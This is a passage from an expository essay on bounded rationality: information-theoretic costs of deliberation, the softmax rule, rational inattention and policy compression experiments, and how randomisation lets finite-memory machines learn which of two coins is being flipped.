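which is the value that the softmax rule maximises, with kT in place of 1/β. This is why β has the name "inverse temperature". *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) describes the same step in terms of potentials. Deliberation adds a potential to each possible state, and the negative of that potential is the gain in utility.

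Icard calls the step a substantive reinterpretation. A cell is "good" if compressing it takes little work, but the strength of a chess move has nothing to do with the energy a player uses to settle on it. The step also assumes that energy and utility trade at a fixed rate. For the gas, the work for each cell determines where the gas ends up, because π(a) must be proportional to δ(a)e^(−W(a)/kT), which is the softmax rule. But an agent's utilities stay the same whatever probabilities it settles on, so the step turns an identity about a gas into a goal that an agent might meet well or badly.

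The physical minimum is also far too small to explain why thinking is hard. A human brain uses roughly 20 watts, which each second supplies the minimum energy for about 7 × 10²¹ bits at body temperature. The formula for the gas holds only for slow compression, and faster compression takes more work. Ortega and Braun's antelope must pick an escape route at once, which leaves no time for slow compression.

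Defenders of the argument can accept all this. Icard notes that the cost in any real brain or computer will be greater than the minimum, and he hypothesises that some conversion factor β will still describe it accurately. That is reasonable to test, but the gas example no longer gives us much reason to believe it. We would need to know whether the costs in a brain are proportional to relative entropy, and a cost could be many times the minimum without being proportional to it.

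Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) link the entropy cost of making choice less random to the brain. They balance this cost against the value of outcomes, and they also derive imprecise choice from normalisation, a neural computation that researchers have found in the brain's representation of value. However, an agent can move away from its default without making its choice less random. The agent with the bad habit had default probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. With β = 2, deliberation moves it 0.37 nats from its default, but the entropy of its choice rises slightly, from 0.95 to 0.99 nats.

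### Counting draws

An agent that searches by sampling pays in a more familiar way, with the time it takes to examine options. In the accept-or-reject procedure from the previous section, where U\* is the highest utility available, the probability that the agent accepts any given draw is

Σ δ(a) e^(β(EU(a) − U\*)) = Z e^(−βU\*).

The average number of draws, E[N], is one divided by this probability, or e^(βU\*)/Z, as Braun and Ortega (2014), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality and ε-Optimality*, point out. We already know that (1/β) ln Z is the value of the softmax choice π\*, its expected utility minus its cost. Substituting this gives

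ln E[N] = D(π\* ‖ δ) + β(U\* − Σ π\*(a) EU(a)).

So relative entropy never exceeds the logarithm of the average number of draws. The gap between them is β times the utility the agent loses by not always taking the best action. The figures for our three actions with a uniform default are as follows.

| β | Average number of draws | Logarithm of that number | Relative entropy from the default |
|---|---|---|---|
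| 0.5 | 1.26 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 2.76 | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 2.98 | 1.09 | 1.06 |

As β grows, the logarithm and the relative entropy both approach ln 3, or about 1.10. But at β = 0.5, when the agent hardly deliberates, the logarithm is about eleven times the relative entropy.

Ortega and colleagues explain the gap with a more general model of search. An agent draws points at random from a set B until it hits a target set A inside it. The number of draws, N, averages 1/Pr(A|B). They want a measure of cost that depends only on Pr(A|B), falls as that probability rises, and adds up across stages if the agent first narrows B to a set between B and A. The only such measure is a multiple of ln E[N]. They split this cost in the same way as the work on the gas, into relative entropy and the average cost of accepting an option, and define an option's utility as a constant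 minus its acceptance cost. In our example, an action's acceptance cost is U\* − EU(a). The gap arises because they count this cost as lost utility, which leaves only relative entropy from the original search cost.

But if each draw takes a second, the time an agent spends deliberating is proportional to the number of draws, not its logarithm. To become certain of one action among 2²⁰ equally likely ones, the agent needs about a million draws on average, while the relative entropy is only 20 bits. The number of draws also depends on what the agent knows about its options. Suppose the agent with three actions and β = 10 knows only that no action is worth more than 1.5. It then has to use 1.5 in place of U\*, and it makes 442 draws on average instead of three. Its choice probabilities stay the same, so the relative entropy is still 1.06 nats.

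The logarithm makes sense if the agent can search in stages, first finding the half that contains the best action, then the correct half of that half, and so on. Each stage takes two draws on average, so twenty stages take about 40 draws, and the number of draws grows in proportion to the number of bits. This only works if the agent can tell at each stage whether it has the correct half, as you can when you look up a name in an alphabetical list. Ortega and colleagues' example of a hard choice is finding the longest straw in a large, disordered pile. The agent can't tell which half of the pile contains the longest straw without measuring the straws, so being certain of finding it takes closer to a million draws than to 40.

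### Costs built from elementary steps

Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, start from the fact that the cost of deliberation depends on the procedure and on which resource we count. They ask what all reasonable costs have in common, without assuming that costs are additive.

Gottwald and Braun's basic unit is the elementary computation, which moves some probability from one option to another that is at least as likely. It reverses a transfer that economists use to define inequality, in which a richer person gives money to a poorer one without the two changing places. If the agent starts from a uniform default, every elementary computation makes its choice less uncertain, and the only condition on a cost is that it rises with each one. They also extend the idea to other defaults.

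Many costs meet this condition, and they can differ in which of two decisions they rank as harder. Suppose three actions are equally likely by default, and one agent ends up with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 while another ends up with 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. No series of elementary computations leads from either result to the other. Relative entropy gives the second agent a slightly higher cost, 0.155 nats against 0.148. The quadratic cost Σ (π(a) − δ(a))²/δ(a) is higher for the first, 0.32 against 0.26. We can't say which agent worked harder unless we know how they reached their decisions.

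Some of these costs fall when an agent splits a decision into steps. With the quadratic cost, becoming certain of one action out of four costs 3 in a single step, which is also the average number of draws a sampling agent would reject before finding the right action. If the agent halves the options twice, each step costs 1 and the total is 2. If it rules out one action at a time, the total is about 1.83. With 2²⁰ actions, the cost is 1,048,575 in one step and 20 in twenty halvings.

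Relative entropy gives the same total however the agent divides the decision into stages. Gottwald and Braun suggest that it may therefore be the minimum processing cost, which no strategy can reduce. The quadratic cost, for example, is never lower than relative entropy in nats. For the choice among four actions, the relative entropies of the stages always add up to ln 4, or about 1.39, so no way of splitting the choice can bring the quadratic cost below that.

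This is a better defence of the additivity axiom than its intuitive appeal. Even if real deliberation constantly violates the axiom, relative entropy could still describe the effort an agent needs once it has organised its decision as well as possible. A person who has made the same kind of choice for years might come close to this ideal. Someone facing an unfamiliar problem probably would not, and relative entropy would then understate their effort.

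The defence does not apply to every cost that rises with each elementary computation. The squared Hellinger distance, Σ (√π(a) − √δ(a))², is 1 if the agent picks one action out of four in a single step, but totals 1.17 if it halves the options twice. An agent with this cost should therefore avoid splitting a decision into stages. This cost might suit a model of someone who loses time whenever they start a new stage.

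### Rival measures

Researchers still often take relative entropy for granted. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), for instance, uses it to model the limited rationality of people helped by an assistant. Others have begun to replace it. *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (2026) keeps the trade-off between performance and cost but also considers quadratic and Hellinger costs.

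*Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) points out that relative entropy is infinite when an agent moves to an action that its default excludes. The paper instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability the agent moves and how far. Suppose a driver normally travels at exactly 50 kilometres an hour. The relative entropy of a switch to either 51 or 90 is infinite, but the Wasserstein distance is 40 times as large for the switch to 90. This cost breaks the relabelling axiom because it depends on which actions are close to each other. That seems right for speeds or prices, but it is less useful for a choice between unrelated options, where we have no measure of how far apart they are.

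*Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs* (2026) uses behavioural evidence to estimate α, the single parameter of a family of costs that includes relative entropy (α = −1) and the squared Hellinger distance (α = 0). The paper assumes that all subjects share the same α but lets the overall scale of the cost vary between them. Its estimate is around 3, far from the value for relative entropy. The estimate concerns the cost of learning about a situation, for which the standard measure is mutual information, an average of relative entropies, so it does not directly test the cost of moving away from a fixed default.

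## Where the default comes from when an agent faces many situations

The softmax rule works with any default distribution, so a modeller who is free to pick the default can explain almost any single choice. An agent that faces many situations gives us more evidence, because its default can stay the same while its choices change.

Let P(s) be the probability of meeting situation s, and let Q(s, a) be the expected utility of action a in that situation. The agent's policy gives each action a probability P(a|s) in each situation.

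### A uniform default in every situation

The simplest assumption is that all actions are equally likely by default, and that the agent pays for moving away from this default every time it acts. With K actions, the relative entropy of P(·|s) from the uniform distribution is ln K − H(P(·|s)), where H is now the entropy in nats. Apart from the constant ln K, paying 1/β for each nat of relative entropy is therefore the same as receiving a bonus of 1/β for each nat of entropy that remains. Over a sequence of steps t, with reward r at each step, the agent maximises

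Σₜ E[r(sₜ, aₜ) + (1/β) H(P(·|sₜ))].

This is the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, programs learn from rewards by trial and error. Engineers add the entropy bonus mostly to keep a program trying different actions, so that it doesn't settle on the first one that works.

The bonus also affects which situations the agent seeks out. Suppose one room has a door worth 1 and a door worth 0, while another has two doors worth 1 each. An agent without limits values both rooms at 1. A bounded agent with β = 2 and a uniform default also values the second room at 1, because it can pick a door there without thinking, but it values the first at only ½ ln[(e² + 1)/2], or about 0.72, after the penalty for deliberation. It would give up as much as 0.28 to be in the room where mistakes don't matter. The agent still follows the softmax rule at each step, but Q has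 to include future penalties or bonuses.

The constant ln K is harmless only if the agent can't influence how many actions it has to choose from or how many steps it takes. An agent that receives a bonus for every random move can gain by prolonging a task, whereas one that is penalized for every deliberate move has no such incentive.

Under a uniform default, acting from habit also counts as effortful. Suppose a doctor chooses between two drugs and gives every patient the same one without examining anybody. Each prescription moves her ln 2 nats away from even odds, exactly as far as a colleague who examines every patient and always chooses correctly. If this distance is meant to measure mental effort, it seems wrong for the two doctors to be equal.

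### The agent's own habits as the default

Icard suggests using the long-run frequency of each action as its default probability:

P(a) = Σ P(s) P(a|s), summed over the situations.

The doctor with one favourite drug then pays nothing, because she never departs from her habit. For any other policy, the average cost is

Σ P(s) P(a|s) ln[P(a|s)/P(a)], summed over situations and actions.

If we multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by P(s), and write P(s, a) for P(s)P(a|s), this becomes

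I(S; A) = Σ P(s, a) ln[P(s, a)/(P(s)P(a))],

which is the mutual information between situations and actions. It measures how much someone who sees only the agent's action learns, on average, about the situation. We call it policy complexity when we use it as the cost of a policy. It is zero if the agent acts with the same probabilities everywhere.

An agent would also have a reason to adopt this default if it could choose one. For any fixed default δ, the average relative entropy over situations is

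Σ P(s) D(P(·|s) ‖ δ) = I(S; A) + D(P ‖ δ),

where P on its own stands for the agent's action frequencies. The last term is zero when δ equals P and positive otherwise, so the agent's own frequencies are the cheapest default it can have.

This gives us the best policy without any new calculus. For any default, the best policy is the softmax rule in each situation. For any policy, the best default is the policy's own action frequencies. The best pair must meet both conditions, so

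P(a|s) = P(a) e^(βQ(s, a)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. The rule is circular, because P(a) depends on the policy that it helps to determine. Garrido-Pérez, Simoens and colleagues (2026), in *Including the Cost of Irreducible Uncertainty in the Policy Compression Framework*, describe the standard solution, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. We guess P(a), calculate the policy, recalculate P(a) from the policy, and repeat. If the first guess gives every action some probability, and if the agent's actions don't affect which situations it meets, this leads to the best policy.

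Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, illustrate the trade-off with doctors who prescribe what works reasonably well for most people, because tailoring every treatment takes effort. Suppose that 70% of patients need drug A and 30% need drug B, and that the right drug is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. With β = 2 and a first guess of even odds, successive updates move the frequency of drug A from 0.5 to 0.652, 0.714 and 0.740, until it settles at 0.763. The table gives results for several values of β, with policy complexity in bits.

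| β | Patients who need A: chance of getting A | Patients who need B: chance of getting A | Overall frequency of A | Policy complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.974 | 0.836 | 0.933 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.303 | 0.763 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.016 | 0.703 | 0.82 |

At β = 2 the doctor chooses correctly for 96% of the patients who need A, but for only 70% of those who need B. With a uniform default, she would be right for 88% of each group. Her overall accuracy is 88% in both cases, but the complexity of her policy, meaning how much information about her patients it uses, is 0.35 bits when her default favours the common drug and 0.40 bits when it is uniform.

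In the first row, where β is below ln(7/3), or about 0.85, the doctor prescribes A to everyone. An agent for whom information is very hard to obtain is therefore completely predictable, whereas an agent with a uniform default is at its most random in that case. When β is very large, the doctor is again predictable if we know what each patient needs. Her default is then 70% A and 30% B, but only because her patients vary. Icard makes the general point that the randomness in such a default can come entirely from the environment. The doctor leaves something to chance only at intermediate values of β, where it is worth looking at her patients, but not very closely.

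### Rational inattention

Economists reached the same rule by modeling attention. In rational inattention models, a buyer doesn't know what the options are worth but can find out, and loses utility in proportion to the mutual information between the true values and the buyer's choice. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay derived the choice probabilities for such a buyer in 2015. As Icard explains their idea, the loss measures something like the number of questions the buyer has to ask, perhaps silently, to narrow down the decision.

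In their model, P(a) is the probability that the buyer will choose option a, calculated before the buyer has learned anything. It depends on the buyer's beliefs and on what all the options might be worth. If the options look the same in advance, P(a) can be equal for all of them, which gives the ordinary softmax rule with a uniform default. In the doctor's case, this would happen if half the patients needed one drug and half needed the other.

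This default, unlike a uniform one, does not depend on how we list the actions. Suppose drug A is sold under two brand names. Under rational inattention with β = 2, a patient who needs B still has a 70% chance of getting B. The two brands together have the same probability that A had before, and the doctor can split it however she likes, because choosing a brand without regard to the patient takes no information about the patient.

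The rule can also exclude options altogether. If we add a third drug that is worth 0.6 to every patient, a doctor with β = 2 and a uniform default prescribes it 28% of the time. Under rational inattention, her default gives the drug zero probability, so she never prescribes it. She would start only if it were worth more than about 0.72.

### Policy compression

Psychologists use the same mathematics to study memory. In their policy compression models, the agent sees clearly which situation it is in, but has to store and retrieve what to do there. When its policy is compressed, the agent's actions depend less on the situation.

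*Resource-rational decision making* (Bhui, Lai and Gershman, 2021) uses the rule to explain two habits that psychologists often treat as errors. One is choosing differently when faced with the same decision, which happens when getting enough information to be certain isn't worth the effort. The other is perseveration, which means repeating a familiar action where it is no longer appropriate. The doctor who gives drug A to people who need B is perseverating, because P(A) is high for every patient.

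Some of these models put a fixed limit on policy complexity instead of a penalty on each bit. Suppose several situations are equally common, each has a different correct action, and the agent can use one bit of information. It can be right every time with two situations, but at most about 81% of the time with four and 63% with eight. A limit and a penalty lead to the same set of best policies, but they have different effects when rewards change. If all rewards double, an agent already at its limit keeps the same policy, while an agent with a penalty on each bit uses more information.

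In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) tested the theory on 200 people online. Participants learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. They did three tasks, each with a control condition.

In the first task, one picture appeared 90 times and the others 30 times each. When people made a mistake on one of the rarer pictures, they tended to press the key that was right for the common one, although the other wrong key was equally good. The effects were small, at 0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations for the two rarer pictures. People also earned more than when the pictures were equally common, and their policy complexity did not change significantly.

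In the second task, one key always earned a reward for all three pictures. For two of the pictures, another key always earned a reward as well. People preferred the shared key for these two pictures, by 0.31 and 0.34 standard deviations. Their policies were simpler than in the control condition, yet they earned more reward. Neither a standard reinforcement-learning model nor one that adds a separate working memory predicts this preference.

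In the third task, Lai and Gershman cut the time for each response from two seconds to one. Policy complexity and earnings both fell by about half a standard deviation, and people's choices became more random. Two of the pictures had the same best key, and under time pressure people wrongly pressed it for the third picture more often. Lai and Gershman expected this because they model choosing an action as decoding it from memory bit by bit, so people can decode fewer bits in less time.

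They also reanalysed an earlier experiment with 40 people who learned different numbers of pictures. The bias towards frequently correct keys was present for every number of pictures. It grew slightly as the number rose, but perhaps not steadily.

The theory predicts these biases, but some of them could have other explanations. Participants knew that pictures could share a correct key, so they had good reason to try a key that had worked for another picture, and little reason to keep looking once it was rewarded every time. Lai and Gershman acknowledge that motor habits could also produce some perseveration. Most participants earned less than the best policy of the same complexity would have, so at least some of their errors had causes other than the limit on complexity.

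Liu and colleagues asked whether people behave as if each bit has a price. They report four experiments:

| Participants | What varied | When policy complexity was higher |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | pause between trials: 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds | longer pauses |
| 99 | number of pictures: 2, 4 or 6 | more pictures |
| 153 | number of pictures: 2, 6 or 7 | more pictures |
| 119 | larger reward: 0.025 or 2.5 cents | higher reward |

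The pauses matter because careful responses take longer. If the next trial starts immediately, a person can earn more per minute by answering quickly and less accurately. If there is a long pause before the next trial, taking an extra fraction of a second to answer makes less difference to earnings per minute.

The last experiment is the most useful for distinguishing a penalty for using information from a limit on how much people can use, because every trial took 1.5 seconds however fast people answered. People used more information when more money was at stake, as we would expect if they weigh the penalty against the reward. There may also be a limit that they did not reach.

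In all four experiments, people used less information than would have maximised their earnings if there were no penalty for using more. Liu and colleagues compared three models of policy complexity: one with no penalty, one with a constant penalty per bit, and one with a penalty that rises with each additional bit. The rising-penalty model predicted behaviour best in every experiment. In the first, it scored 162, against 134 for the constant penalty and −404 for no penalty, where higher is better. In the last, the scores were −149, −276 and −520, in the same order.

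This is good evidence that there is a cost, but weaker evidence about its exact shape. Liu and colleagues preregistered their predictions about behaviour, but not their comparison of costs. In the low-reward condition of the last experiment, less than a cent was at stake in total, so participants should have ignored the pictures. They didn't, and to fit the models the researchers had to assume that a correct answer felt worth 75% as much as in the high-reward condition.

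If the penalty for each extra bit does rise with complexity, the rule for P(a|s) can still hold with a variable β. Suppose that each trial takes a fixed time and that a policy with complexity I carries a penalty of θ₁I + θ₂I², measured in the same units as reward. At the best level of I, the reward from one more bit equals the added penalty, so 1/β = θ₁ + 2θ₂I. A person who uses more information then faces a higher penalty for each extra bit, so we can't treat β as constant across tasks.

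People may save effort before they start to compare actions. In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, Liu and Gershman (2025) also model how people choose which actions to consider. Their account offers a reason why people are known to consider actions that are good in general, and their experiment suggests that people simplify even easy tasks in this way.

Garrido-Pérez and colleagues question whether mutual information covers the whole cost. Someone who always presses the same key has a policy complexity of zero, but so does someone who presses four keys at random. They argue that the second policy should be more demanding, because it involves remembering four actions. Lai and Gershman, too, had to add the entropy of the choice to policy complexity when they modelled response times. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues therefore add η times the average entropy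 that remains once the agent knows its situation, where η lies between 0 and 1. The rule becomes

P(a|s) ∝ [P(a) e^(βQ(s, a))]^(1/(1 − η)),

which makes choices less random as η grows. They have not yet fitted this model to data. It will be harder to fit than the original, because the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm no longer comes with a guarantee of finding the best policy. Slow responses are also ambiguous evidence for the extra cost, since people may be slow because two options are nearly as good as each other, and not because randomness is tiring.

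Whether a model should count leftover randomness as part of an agent's effort depends partly on whether it measures the effort of learning or of acting. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning With Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2024) applies mutual information to learning. Its agent may decide that finding the best action would take too long and aim for an easier target. The paper measures how much the agent must learn for a given target as the mutual information between that target and the unknown environment. If the target includes a coin toss, experience can't reveal how the coin will land, so the toss's randomness adds nothing to what the agent has to learn. That is a good reason to leave it out of a measure of learning, but the agent still has to produce the toss when it acts.

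### Bits of memory

Policy complexity looks much more like a measure of memory than the other costs we have seen. We can make the connection precise with one added assumption, that everything the agent knows about its situation when it acts comes from a memory M with m possible states. Then

I(S; A) ≤ I(S; M) ≤ log₂ m,

with all quantities in bits. The first inequality holds because an action can't reveal more about the situation than the memory behind it does. The second holds because m states can't carry more than log₂ m bits. Mutual information is therefore a lower bound on the memory that a policy needs. Icard mentions a theorem of this kind by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield, and stresses that it, too, needs auxiliary assumptions.

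A lower bound can be far below what an agent needs. At β = 2 the doctor's policy has a complexity of 0.35 bits, but a memory must have a whole number of states. With one state she has to treat all patients alike, while a second state lets her record which drug each patient needs and never make a mistake. If memory is her only limit, she has no use for the random policy in between.

Suppose a nurse knows what every patient on a very long list needs, but her note to the doctor is too short to record it all. Information theory shows that a note of little more than 0.35 bits per patient is enough for the doctor to give the right drug 88% of the time. To get that close to 0.35 bits, the nurse has to deal with many patients together. She and the doctor can both follow fixed rules, but their mistakes will seem random to anyone who looks at one patient at a time.

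The agent uses its bits of memory to act more precisely, and the randomness is the imprecision that it hasn't used bits to remove. So randomness does not substitute for memory here. A doctor with no memory at all does best by always prescribing A, which is worth 0.7 on average, while tossing a fair coin would be worth 0.5.

The coin does help the one-state machine that has to go left exactly twice in four moves. The machine's policy complexity is also zero, since it has no information about which move it is on, but the value of each move depends on the other three. If it goes left with probability q each time, it succeeds with probability 6q²(1 − q)², which is zero at q = 0 and q = 1 and highest at q = ½. The doctor's patients are separate cases, so the weighted-average argument against randomising still applies to her.

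## Randomness as a resource: learning with too little memory

Randomness can help an agent with little memory both act and learn. Suppose someone flips a coin forever. The coin lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, and the agent at first considers both rates equally likely. After each flip it guesses which rate is the true one, and it wants to be right as often as possible in the long run. An agent with unlimited memory could count the tails and would eventually almost never be wrong.

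In *Learning with Finite Memory*, Hellman and Cover (1970) asked how well an agent can learn with only m memory states. Their agent is a finite automaton with a guess attached to each state. Its rule for moving between states may involve chance, but never changes.

### Two coins and two states

Icard uses these two coins to show what chance adds when m = 2. Consider a deterministic machine that starts by guessing the 99% coin and switches its guess for good at the first tail. After n flips, its average chance of being right is

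½(1 + 0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ).

The machine's accuracy reaches 85% after 25 flips, but then falls to 68% after 100, 57% after 200 and 50.3% after 500. It falls because even the 99% coin eventually lands tails, and the machine cannot return to its earlier state after that.

Another deterministic machine guesses the 99% coin after every head and the 90% coin after every tail. It is right 99% of the time with the 99% coin and 10% of the time with the 90% coin, or 54.5% on average, however many flips there are. No two-state deterministic machine does better in the long run.

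Now suppose the machine switches to the 90% coin at a tail, as before, but returns to its first guess with probability ε after each head. Let p be the coin's chance of heads, and let x be the share of the time that the machine spends guessing the 99% coin. In the long run it must leave this guess as often as it returns to it, so

x(1 − p) = (1 − x)pε.

The odds of a wrong guess are therefore (1 − x)/x = 1/(99ε) with the 99% coin and x/(1 − x) = 9ε with the 90% coin.

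| ε | Wrong with the 99% coin | Wrong with the 90% coin | Right on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 8% | 71% |
| 0.034 | 23% | 23% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 47% | 72% |
| 1 | 1% | 90% | 54.5% |

The top and bottom rows are the two deterministic machines. Whatever ε is, the two odds multiply to 9/99, or 1/11, so changing ε reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. The average error is lowest when the odds are equal, so 1/(99ε) = 9ε and ε = 1/√891 ≈ 0.034. The odds of a wrong guess are then 1/√11 with either coin, and the average error is 1/(√11 + 1), or about 23%.

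This works because a tail is much stronger evidence than a head. The 90% coin is ten times as likely as the 99% coin to land tails, but the 99% coin is only 1.1 times as likely to land heads, so it takes about 24 heads to cancel one tail. A machine with two states can't count to 24. But if it returns to its first guess with a probability of 0.034 at each head, it returns after about 30 heads on average. The random return roughly substitutes for a counter, although the machine will sometimes return after one head and sometimes after a hundred.

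A deterministic counter takes more memory. For example, a machine could guess the 99% coin whenever the last ten flips were all heads. It would be right 78% of the time, but it would need eleven states to count the heads in a row.

The randomised machine does better only if the flipping goes on long enough. For the first 58 flips, the deterministic machine, which switches for good, is better. An agent that knew it had to give its final answer after 25 flips would be right 85% of the time with the deterministic machine and about 80% with the randomised one.

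### More states

When the machine has more than two states, Hellman and Cover arrange them in a row. One end stands for a firm belief in the 99% coin and the other for a firm belief in the 90% coin. A head moves the machine one step towards the 99% end, and a tail moves it one step towards the 90% end. Once the machine reaches either end, it leaves with only a small probability each time it sees evidence against its guess.

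We can work out its error as before. In the long run, the machine crosses from each state to the next as often as it crosses back. With the 99% coin, heads are 99 times as common as tails, so each step towards the 99% end therefore multiplies the time spent in a state by 99. With the 90% coin, each step multiplies it by 9. The small probabilities of leaving the ends change these figures, but by the same factor for both coins. Over m − 1 steps, the ratio of time at the 99% end to time at the other end is therefore (99/9)^(m − 1), or 11^(m − 1), times as large for the 99% coin as for the 90% coin.

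If the machine rarely leaves the ends, it spends almost no time in between. By adjusting how much harder it is to leave one end than the other, we can make both errors equal, which gives odds of 11^((m − 1)/2) in favour of the right guess. In general, the lowest possible error is

1/(γ^((m − 1)/2) + 1),

where γ is the largest factor by which a single observation can favour one hypothesis, times the largest factor by which one can favour the other. For our coins, γ = (0.99/0.9) × (0.1/0.01) = 11. With m = 2 the formula gives 23%, as it should.

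| States | Lowest error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 8.3% |
| 4 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0.02% |

Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, sketch the proof that no machine can beat this. For each state, they divide the share of time the machine spends there with one coin by the share it spends there with the other, then order the states by this ratio. A state with a very high or very low ratio is good evidence about the coin. But the machine can only change state in response to a flip, and each flip gives limited evidence, so the ratio can't grow by more than a factor of γ from one state to the next. Across all m states, it can grow by a factor of at most γ^(m − 1), which the machine above achieves.

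With three or more states, a machine can get as close to the lowest error as we like but can't reach it, because it has to spend some time away from the ends. The closer it gets, the more rarely it leaves the ends and the longer it takes to settle. The formula also assumes that both coins are equally likely at the start. If the agent thinks one coin is more than 11 times as likely as the other, two states are too few for it to gather useful evidence, and it should stick with its first opinion.

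Even the best machine does badly when the coins are nearly alike. If the chance of heads is either 0.5 or 0.501, γ is only about 1.004, and a machine with 500 states is still wrong 27% of the time. In *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory*, Cover and Hellman (1970) get the same figure for an agent that also chooses which of two such coins to flip.

### Why the agent can't fix its tosses in advance

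The weighted-average argument seems to apply to these machines too. A randomised machine's accuracy is an average over all the sequences of random tosses it might make, so at least one fixed sequence must do as well as the average. It seems we could build that sequence into the machine instead of tossing at random.

But the machine would need a clock to keep track of which toss it had reached. Counting a million tosses takes about 20 bits, and counting forever takes unlimited memory. The original machine needs only one bit because it responds to every head in the same way.

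If an agent has a clock that isn't counted as memory, it needs very little other memory. According to a survey by Berg and his co-authors, Thomas Cover showed in 1969 that a machine with a clock and four states can make its error as small as we like, and Jack Koplowitz later reduced the number of states to three. Cover's machine alternates between waiting for an unbroken run of heads and waiting for an unbroken run of tails, and changes its guess when it sees one. The required runs slowly get longer. We can choose their lengths so that, with one coin, the required runs of heads keep occurring forever while the required runs of tails eventually stop, and the reverse happens with the other coin. The machine is deterministic, but it needs the clock to determine how long the current run should be. Hellman and Cover require that the rule never change so that the agent can't use a clock as extra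 memory.

Chandrasekaran argued in 1970 that randomisation itself requires memory. If so, a fair comparison would have to count the memory used to generate the random tosses.

### How much memory chance saves

In some problems, randomness saves very little memory. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and the task is to guess which. A deterministic counter can move up one state after a head and down one after a tail, and guess 60% when it is in the upper half of its range. *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) gives the error of such a counter, which is 1/(1.5^(m/2) + 1) when the number of states m is even. The lowest error with randomisation is 1/(1.5^(m − 1) + 1). The two are equal for m = 2. With four states, the counter is wrong 31% of the time and the best randomised machine 23%, but a counter with six states also gets to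 23%. In general, a counter needs 2m − 2 states to match a randomised machine with m, so randomness always saves less than one bit of memory.

The same counter is useless for our original coins, because both land heads most of the time and push it to the same end. The obvious alternatives use a lot of memory. A machine needs 2ᵏ states to store the last k flips, and around k² states to count the tails in a block of k flips, because it must also track its place in the block.

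*Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* (Berg, Shayevitz and Ordentlich, 2020) describes a smaller machine that waits for a rare but very informative event. For our coins, it could wait for either 71 heads in a row or two tails in a row, then make a final guess. This takes 74 states, and the machine is wrong about 0.8% of the time. A randomised machine can be equally accurate with five states. The difference looks smaller in bits, at 6.2 versus 2.3.

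Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, proved that there is no upper limit to how much memory randomisation can save. For any number of states m, there are problems in which every deterministic machine with m states does barely better than a coin toss, while a randomised machine with two states is almost always right.

To see how this happens, suppose one coin lands tails 10,000 times as often as the other, but tails are extremely rare with both. γ is then about 10,000, so the best randomised machine with two states is wrong only 1% of the time. It returns to its first guess with a very small probability at each head. With either coin, a deterministic machine with m states receives enormous runs of heads. During each run it soon starts repeating the same cycle of states, so it can't distinguish a long run from one 10,000 times longer. As tails become rarer, the share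 of time the machine spends in each state approaches the same limit for both coins, and its error approaches one half. There are only finitely many deterministic machines with m states, so we can make tails rare enough to bring the error of all of them close to one half.

Yet Hellman showed a year later that, for any given problem, a deterministic machine needs only a fixed number of extra bits to beat the best randomised one, however much memory the randomised machine has. With randomisation, each added state divides the error by at most about √γ. Hellman constructs deterministic machines in which each added state also divides the error by a constant factor, though a smaller one. If C deterministic states reduce the error as much as one randomised state does, a deterministic machine with Cm states matches a randomised one with m. Multiplying the number of states by C takes log₂ C extra bits,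 which become a negligible fraction of the memory as it grows.

The results are compatible because C depends on the problem. Hellman and Cover choose the number of states first and then find coins hard enough to defeat every deterministic machine of that size, whereas Hellman chooses the coins first and then adds as many bits as they require. For the 99% and 90% coins, Berg and colleagues' formula for waiting for runs implies that C is at most about 18 when memories are large, so randomising saves at most about four bits. If tails are a hundred times rarer with both coins, waiting for runs needs about 2,200 times as many states as a randomised machine, or 11 extra bits.

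Whether to measure memory in states or bits depends on what we want to know. Hellman points out that the cost of a computer's memory is best measured in bits, and four bits are negligible for a computer with a gigabyte to spare. But they could be most of the memory of a simple organism or device with only a handful of states.

Berg and colleagues measure how much the two kinds of machine can differ. Suppose one coin lands heads 25% of the time and the other lands heads with a higher probability p. The table gives the factor by which each added state divides the error once the memory is large.

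| p | With randomisation | Without randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.2 | at most 2.4 |
| 0.99 | 17 | at most 2.9 |
| 0.9999 | 173 | at most 3.3 |

As p approaches one, the factor for randomised machines grows without limit, while the factor for deterministic ones approaches 4, because a deterministic machine can't make a move rarer than the flip that triggers it. With the 25% coin, every move it can make from a given state has a probability of at least one quarter, so it can't make its best states as hard to leave as a randomised machine can. The time it spends in each state falls off gradually from one state to the next. There is always some state in which it spends a fair amount of time whichever coin it is flipping, and its guess there will often be wrong.

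Randomness does not always change how quickly error falls as memory grows. The 2023 survey gives the example of an agent that must estimate the coin's chance of heads as a number and is penalised by the square of its error. Randomised machines may still have a somewhat smaller error here, but it shrinks at the same rate as that of deterministic machines.

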